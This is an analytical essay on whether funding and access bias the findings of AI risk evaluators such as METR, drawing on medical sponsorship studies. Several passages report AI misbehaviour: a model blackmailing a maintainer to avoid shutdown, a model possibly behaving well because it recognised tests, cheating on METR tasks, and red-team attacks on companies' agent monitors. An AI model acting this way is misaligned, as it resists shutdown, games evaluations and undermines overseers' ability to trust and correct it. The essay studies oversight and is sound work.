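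Misconduct that a model learned from stories, such as blackmail, is still dangerous. The hypothesis also fits some kinds of misconduct better than others. Blackmail to avoid shutdown is a familiar plot, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's attack came from training that rewarded finishing tasks. If they are right, removing frightening stories from the internet would not have protected the maintainer.

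## Whether funding and access change what is reported

Medical researchers have spent about 25 years testing for a funding effect, which is a consistent tendency for studies to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes their usual method, which is to collect trials in one area of treatment, sort them by funder and compare the results. This works because most trial reports declare their funding and trials in one area are often similar enough to combine in a single calculation.

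### Drug and device studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials. Lisa Bero, one of its five authors, had argued the year before that strong convictions should not count as conflicts of interest. The table compares company-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding.

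| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means favourable results were 27 percent more common in company-sponsored studies. If 50 out of 100 unsponsored studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference, and the last row comes from only six papers.

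Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because trials are expensive and a company may pay mainly to test drugs it already expects to work. But a company can also compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, measure many outcomes and report only the favourable ones, or leave failed trials unpublished. A trial with too low a comparison dose or selectively reported outcomes can still be properly randomised and blinded. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the biases covered by standard checks could not explain the gap.

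The last row is harder to explain innocently because it compares each study's conclusions with its own results, so companies testing better drugs would not account for the difference. Some sponsored studies seem to have more favourable conclusions than their data supported.

A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found the same pattern in 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by companies and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The study reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, but favourable results were only about 15 percent more common in the company-only trials. The study covered only the most cited trials, and successful trials probably attract more citations, so the high rates in both groups may not apply to trials in general.

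### Whether the same thing happens with AI risk

A charity that funds research on a danger has a different interest from a drug company. Its founders and donors already believe in the danger, so we expect any funding effect to make the findings more alarming.

A few medical studies have looked at sponsors with opposing interests. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificial sweeteners affect weight, including four funded by the sweetener industry and four funded by competing industries. Three of the four sweetener-industry reviews had favourable results, compared with 1 of 23 reviews without industry funding. The first rate is 17 times the second, but with so few reviews the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 127.

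Three of the four reviews funded by sweetener companies were rated at high risk of bias, as were three of the four funded by competitors and 20 of the 23 others. Someone who looked only at methods would have found all three groups about equally poor and missed the link between funding and results.

The Cochrane figures can't be used as numerical estimates for AI. Thousands of drug trials measure roughly the same thing, whether patients did better on one treatment than on another, while AI evaluators choose different models, tests and thresholds for concern. The AI company, rather than the charity, is also the closest match to a drug company, because it has a product to sell and controls the material outsiders need to study that product.

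Many evaluators have two conflicting interests. METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and its stated mission is to publish evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. Its beliefs and donors give it a reason to find danger, but it also has a reason to be gentle with AI companies because it needs access from them. There is no reason to expect these incentives to cancel out, since the first concerns AI in general and the second concerns a particular company.

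### Company money in AI ethics

The best-known count of company ties in AI research covers university scholars. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) checked the websites and published CVs of the computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for links to 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. They named the study after Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco industry recruited sympathetic scientists.

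Abdalla and Abdalla found 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Of the 33 whose funding information was available, 19 (58 percent) had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. The number rises to 32 if the count also includes company money for graduate study and any past job, consultancy or internship. Of the 17 opinion articles on AI and society they examined in *Nature* and *Science*, 10 had at least one author with such a tie.

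The 58 percent figure is uncertain because the funding of 16 professors is unknown. If none of them had received company money, the true share would be 39 percent, and if all of them had, it would be 71 percent. The share was also 58 percent among professors who worked on AI of any kind, where 48 of the 83 with known funding had received direct company money. The companies were funding a great deal of AI research, and these figures give no sign that they singled out ethicists.

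Abdalla and Abdalla collected their data before Anthropic existed, when the complaint was that company money made scholars treat fairness as a technical problem that companies could fix. They did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded scholars, and said they could not prove any intention to influence research.

Their tobacco history describes an effect that a comparison of papers' conclusions would miss. By 1986 the industry's research council had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers, but most of the money had gone to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Each paper might have been accurate, but the council did harm by not funding more research on those effects.

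Technology companies treat funding as a reason for doubt when it suits them. Abdalla and Abdalla mention a blog post in which Google questioned the work of one of its critics, the Campaign for Accountability, because the group received money from Google's rival Oracle.

### The AI Impacts survey of researchers

Critics have often cited surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy, as evidence that funding makes reported findings more alarming. These surveys are the main source for the claim that many AI researchers think their work could lead to human extinction.

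The claim spread after the 2022 survey, often as a statement that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction. In 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traced it to its source. AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 researchers, of whom 738 replied, and only 162 had answered the question behind the claim. People who repeated the figure often left out that the question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction.

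The survey's low response rate is a bigger problem than the small number of people, 162, who answered this question. AI Impacts gave different questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents, so the 162 were a fair sample of those who took part. With a sample of that size, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The low response rate could bias the results, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future.

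Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 responses and a response rate of about 15 percent. They asked the extinction question in three versions. The median answer was 5 percent for two of them and 10 percent for the third, which asked about people being unable to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

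Grace replies that the researchers tried to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the danger by offering payment and revealing little about the survey's content before people agreed to take part. This is a sensible precaution, though recipients could still get some idea of the subject from the name of the group emailing them, AI Impacts.

If 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, but the 85 percent who did not respond would have been only half as likely to do so, the figure for all researchers would be about 22 percent. That is well below the headline figure, but still a surprisingly large share to think their own field might destroy humanity.

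Wording can have an even larger effect. The 2023 survey asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. The two events sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. Whoever writes the questions therefore has a lot of influence over the answers.

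None of this shows that Open Philanthropy's money affected the result. AI Impacts published its questions and itself reported the awkward difference between the two forecasts, which a group trying to mislead would be unlikely to do. A body with no ties to the field's donors could check the result by asking a new sample the same questions and following up with people who don't reply.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

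OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test of AI models including its own, and the public did not know. Epoch AI released this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models could solve about 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

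Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the work. In January 2025, after a contractor complained publicly, Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It said its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI owned most of the problems and could see most of the solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back. According to Epoch, OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them.

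In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved only about 10 percent of the problems. The lower score looks like an example of the funding effect, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because other things could explain it. The released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems in the meantime.

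There is also no sign that the money led Epoch to make the problems easier, and the group published a result that embarrassed its client. But the contract did change what Epoch told people. For at least several weeks, readers who thought FrontierMath was an independent test could not have known to be more careful. A high score suited OpenAI commercially, and people who fear rapid progress could cite it as a warning, so both sides of this dispute had the same reason not to examine it closely.

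### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence than a single scandal about whether access changes what is reported. Anthropic publishes these reports to argue that its models pose little danger. In 2026 METR reviewed three of these arguments, each time under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would take harmful actions of its own that contributed to a later catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) examined the risk of the same model automating scientific research. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as of that summer.

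| Review | View of Anthropic's argument | View of the risk | Changes during Anthropic's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Significant flaws in the reasoning for 8 of 15 claims | Very low but not negligible | One minor point made vaguer |
| May | Evidence inadequate | Very low | No redactions |
| October | "Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | Low, as a best guess | No redactions; minor changes of wording |

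In March METR criticised Anthropic's tests because Claude might have recognised them as tests and behaved well for that reason. METR also listed misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not explained, including 19 cases of cheating on METR's own tasks. It had found 5 such cases for the previous model, but had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

Much of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not do dangerous research rested on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five first answered that this was likely or already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

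In March METR treated this as a minor issue and wrote that all five had changed their answers. By May it had learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assumed Anthropic would correct this mistake but kept other objections. One was that the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50 percent, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1 percent.

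METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research after months of public use. In October Jurkovic and colleagues again thought that Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do great harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

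This counts against the idea that access has made METR a mouthpiece for Anthropic. A reviewer anxious to please would not have told readers that a company's main evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic allowed the reviews to be published. Anthropic would also have taken some risk by suppressing the March or May review, because METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report.

But METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all three reviews. Of the 15 claims it rated in March, it agreed with 9, mostly agreed with 5, was uncertain about 1 and disagreed with none. The risk may have been low, in which case any competent reviewer would have agreed. Or METR may have felt free to criticise the reasoning but not the conclusion, which matters most to Anthropic's customers and regulators. The reviews can't show which explanation is right, because if the risk was low, METR would have agreed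 in either case. A review of a clearly dangerous model would be a much better test.

A determined sceptic could attribute METR's criticisms to its mission of warning about AI and its reassuring conclusions to its need for access. The details of its findings are more persuasive than their overall tone. For example, Anthropic's miscounted answer was a mistake whatever METR's motives for pointing it out, and Anthropic's own account of the survey confirmed it.

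Private information also affected the reviews. In March METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic privately sent it explanations. This is one of the main benefits of access, since an outsider might have kept making a mistaken complaint. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement, because they can't see the explanations and Anthropic chose what to share. Anthropic also shared some unflattering information. It told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had flaws that probably made the model look more capable than it was, which slightly increased METR's suspicion that other experiments had problems too.

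### What METR has held back

The clearest evidence that access affects what is reported comes from METR. In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, it disclosed that companies could withdraw silently and that it had sometimes held back unflattering claims about them.

An evaluator gains nothing by admitting that it left out unflattering claims, so there is little reason to doubt METR's admission. Leaving out such claims makes a company look better, so the direction of the effect is clear, which is unusual in this debate. METR might have had good reasons in particular cases, for instance if a claim depended on confidential information or weak evidence. But a reader of the report can't tell how many claims METR left out or how serious they were.

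If companies can withdraw from an evaluation without the report disclosing it, the report could mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true. Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies, three of which have serious problems, and two of those three withdraw. The published report would show problems at one company out of eight, or about 13 percent, when the real figure was 30 percent. Leaving failed drug trials unpublished creates the same bias. Readers can correct for it only if they know how many companies took part at the start.

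Visible redactions do less damage than an evaluator's own decision to leave out an awkward sentence, because readers at least know that something is missing. In March, METR said that Anthropic had made it rephrase one point about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of its predecessor, and that the change did not affect its main conclusions. The loss was much larger in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

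### What a proper test would need

To find out whether ties change the findings of AI evaluators in general, researchers would need a study like the one Lundh and colleagues did for drugs. They would collect many reports on similar questions, from evaluators with and without ties to the companies or to particular donors. People who did not know who had written or paid for a report would then code its findings, for example by whether it called the risk low, criticised the company's evidence, and had a summary that matched its results. They would need to code alarm about AI in general separately from criticism of a named company, because the expected biases differ.

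The first obstacle to detecting an effect of ties is the number of reports needed. If half of the reports by evaluators without ties were reassuring, and ties had the same effect as drug company sponsorship, about 64 percent of the reports by evaluators with ties would be reassuring. Reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 200 reports in each group. If ties raised the share to 75 percent, about 60 in each group would be enough.

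Finding comparable evaluators is harder still. A group without ties to a company usually has less access, so its conclusions might differ because it saw different evidence, not because of bias. Companies also choose who gets access, and may prefer reviewers who already seem reasonable to them. The best remedy would be to have several evaluators review the same company report with the same documents, or to have someone other than the company assign reviewers at random. Researchers would also need a register of reviews that were started but never published.

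The work described so far falls well short of this. Abdalla and Abdalla recorded ties but not conclusions. METR's reviews contain conclusions, and even ratings that a researcher could use as codes, but they come from one evaluator judging one company.

Researchers may be able to make a before-and-after comparison once Anthropic's employees can donate most of their shares. Some organisations that judge the company will probably accept these donations, while METR, under its present rules, will not. If researchers code what all of these organisations publish now, they can later check whether those that took the money became milder than those that refused it.

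## Whether rules can make evaluators independent

METR was already refusing donations from AI company staff when Dario Amodei suggested it as a watchdog for the whole industry. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of September 2026, he proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators almost the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He said Anthropic would give evaluators this access whether or not its rivals did, and Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

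Evaluators had their own reasons for wanting this. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what such tests miss, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Short visits to the companies had already produced results. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026 in which visitors attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

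### The objections to METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) concluded that it was not. Part of the evidence was METR's own disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre where some AI company staff had desks. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties could not audit a firm, and that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules.

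Gyges also traced METR's indirect funding. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspected that everyone involved had expected the money to reach METR, but admitted that this was impossible to prove. Several prominent METR employees had held senior jobs at Coefficient Giving.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. It also reported that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the companies. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. That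 is a fair answer about the investigation, but METR has since agreed to do further assessments at OpenAI without payment, and the investigator would have a clear conflict of interest in those.

METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier companies' employees, but it does not claim to have no ties. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in the assessment concerned. It accepts free usage in the form of tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models.

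Gyges objected that tokens are worth money, and that METR received millions of dollars' worth of them. The objection is partly right. Tokens that METR uses to test a model are like a car that a manufacturer lends to a safety tester, but METR also uses free tokens for engineering and general research, which saves it money.

Rules could address some of the other complaints better than others. METR could move out of Constellation and keep particular people off particular assessments, but it could not easily change who its staff are friends with. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to judge their models. A rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave few people who could do the work.

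Gyges also thought METR far too small, with about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands. METR may grow, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But more staff would not give it any power over Anthropic. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank cannot dismiss the supervisor after a critical report. METR itself wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore implied more oversight than METR has claimed to offer.

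### The arrangements at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access by 15 October. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Clubic, 2026) reports that six METR staff moved in and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace, and it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms give METR more freedom than it had in its reviews earlier that year, which Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing.

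Anthropic's deal with the consulting firm Accenture is very different, because Anthropic pays for the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

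Anthropic acknowledged the problem with paying its own evaluator and said that money for evaluation should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source existed yet. In October it added that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a huge firm with many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's money, but the loss might be harder for the people at Faculty who do the evaluating. Accenture also has reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic because so many of its staff use Anthropic's product.

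A pooled fund would reduce this dependence but not remove it. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would help to start. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cutting its budget. But all the companies might prefer evaluators who are lenient towards the industry, so the fund would work better if the companies had no vote on grants.

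### The arrangements at OpenAI

In November OpenAI began a pilot with four outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their tasks and the rules they will work under, and the assessors have published some further terms.

| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Study whether models could covertly work against their developers | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
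| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access falls well short of what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce. It also approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for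 and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI can use its right to approve staff to screen them for conflicts of interest, as a careful company should, but it could also use that right to keep out a researcher who has criticised it. Readers would know more if Transluce also published how many people OpenAI rejected.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. The rule on publishing employees' remarks could matter more than the length of the stay. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, such as the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a remark, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers learn that something is missing. Employees already have reason to be careful about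 what they say, since OpenAI had dismissed a researcher weeks earlier over his contact with METR.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, one of seven principles it set out in September. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that OpenAI broke a promise.

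Goodfire has the most complicated interests. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, so a competitor may own part of a firm that assesses OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's task looked much like contract work, which seems right because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. The work is closer to consulting than to inspection, though it could be very useful for safety.

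### AEF-1 and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had already tried to set common terms with AEF-1, a standard from December 2025 that lists minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Among these are that the company under evaluation did not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. The evaluator fills in a checklist about the terms of its work and publishes the answers with its report. METR used the standard in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce plans to use it at OpenAI.

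On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, the forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks frontier AI companies for five things:

- Independent evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, with no other significant business with such companies and no payment that depends on what they find.
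- Several evaluators with different expertise, who may say publicly where they disagree.
- Publication of methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Access equal to that of the company's own senior risk staff.

Accenture appears to break the first condition, since it is both Anthropic's evaluator and a large customer. Transluce's terms fall short of the last condition, and the ban on publishing results about internal models seems to conflict with the third. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, and two of his colleagues had signed the letter only eight weeks before announcing those terms. They were open about the shortfalls and hope for broader access in 2027. Their case shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has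 when a company can choose another one.

Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI and signed the letter, told Curi that the companies' new measures were good but rested only on "their goodwill". The letter also depends on goodwill, since nothing happens to a company that ignores it.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objected that the people setting these conditions did not obviously meet them. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traced the forum's members to a small number of donors, charities and AI companies, much as critics of the wider field had done. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors. He expected people to reply that some donors had given their shares away or that some employees had sold theirs, but he thought this missed the point because the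 public also has to believe that an evaluator is independent.

People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he called the standard "Swiss cheese". He found almost nothing from the large literature on conflicts of interest in its roughly 19 pages, and about a third of its 39 references were to the group's own work.

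His best objection is to the AEF-1 checklist's question about jobs, which asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, finished a consulting contract with it last week or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gave the example of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His recent job at OpenAI was not listed in the report's checklist. Journals routinely ask about past interests. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

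The forum could fix this by adding a few questions. The evaluators' own checklist does not cover conflicts of interest, but OpenAI's rules for its pilot already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

The checklist also misses some conflicts involving relatives. AEF-1 covers shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly, but Bak-Coleman imagined an evaluator who gives his shares to his sister before assessing the company, and no question on the checklist would reveal this. A question about shares also wouldn't reveal that an evaluator's spouse sits on a company's board. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts should cover both cases, but it works only if evaluators notice their own conflicts, and a checklist is meant to catch conflicts they might overlook or prefer not to mention.

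AEF-1 forbids the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly forbid a rival from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives Goodfire as an example of an evaluator in which a competitor has had a stake, though he acknowledged that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over it. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule, under which a guideline panel member with ties to a competing drug or device maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations affected.

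Disclosure does much less to address concerns about future access. An evaluator may worry that a harsh report will mean no invitation next year, and a disclosure form cannot remove that worry, because the company never has to say why it chose someone else. A contract could help by guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the evaluator finds. An outside body could also assign evaluators to companies.

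Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He has a point, given how much of the field's money comes from Anthropic's early investors. But a workable rule would need a threshold, since almost any large foundation owns some shares in Google, Microsoft or Amazon through ordinary investment funds. The rule could, for instance, require disclosure when a major donor has a large part of its wealth in a company that the evaluator assesses. That would cover Tallinn's Anthropic shares but not a pension fund's holding in Google.

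### One assessment under three rules

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much difference the choice of rule makes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration.

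The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Access clearly improved what the public learned. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts. Its central estimate was just below two, and it called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

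In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR disagreed more sharply here than in any of its earlier reviews of the company, and did so two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

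METR also disclosed that one of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. According to Bak-Coleman, the AEF-1 checklist for the assessment still recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. The answer was correct because job talks do not count as employment.

The three rules would treat this tie, and two others that an evaluator might have, as follows:

| Tie | AEF-1 | METR's policy | 48-month journal rule |
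|---|---|---|---|
| Job talks with the company | Missed by the employment question, but covered by the general duty to disclose | Covered if it would reduce a reasonable reader's trust | Recent enough, but covered only if the journal counts job talks as an interest |
| A job at the company that ended a year ago | Same as for job talks | Same test | Covered |
| Close friends at the company | Covered only by the general duty | Same test | Covered only if the journal counts friendships |

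METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is the broadest of the three. Staff must write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have materially less trust in the assessment. Most readers would surely want to know about job talks, so METR was right to disclose them. The test's weakness is that METR applies it to itself. A fixed rule is cruder but leaves less room for self-deception. For this assessment, a 48-month rule would have covered jobs and consulting contracts since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

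None of these rules would necessarily have removed the evaluator from the work. In such a small team, one person could significantly influence a finding that depended heavily on judgement. A rule like the cardiologists' would have let the evaluator gather and explain data, but not help decide the main estimate.

It's also hard to know which way the job talks might have biased the result. An evaluator who hoped to join Anthropic might want to please it, but a finding of rapid acceleration is both a warning to governments and good news for investors. The companion review is easier to interpret, since Anthropic would presumably have preferred METR to agree that its models had not reached the threshold.

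The redactions are a bigger problem for readers than the job talks, and conflict of interest rules do not address them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. The September letter would allow redactions only to protect critical interests, a much narrower right. But Anthropic could argue that secrets about speeding up AI research qualify as both intellectual property and a matter of public safety.

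A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, refused to give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR's ties matter so much here because the public has to trust its judgement on the most important evidence. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting a second body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, check METR's reasoning against the full evidence in confidence.

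### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a perfectly independent evaluator may have little effect. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined what happened after evaluators reported problems. It drew on 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. It classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

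Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, the study found no specific and proportionate response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to state publicly that it was responding to the finding. The study found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

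Public records can miss companies' responses. A company may fix a problem quietly because announcing the fix would draw attention to the flaw, or because several people reported it. It may also correct the fault in its next model without mentioning who found it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 apparently neglected problems, 77 significant findings, or 43 percent of the total, would still have had no response. The records can also make evaluators look less effective than they are if the most serious warnings reach companies in private and never appear in a report. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether companies respond, but weaker evidence that companies fail to respond.

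Stephen Casper, one of the authors, had signed the September letter, so he had publicly favoured stronger arrangements before the study came out. But the study's definition of a response is explicit, so a sceptic could count the cases again using a looser definition.

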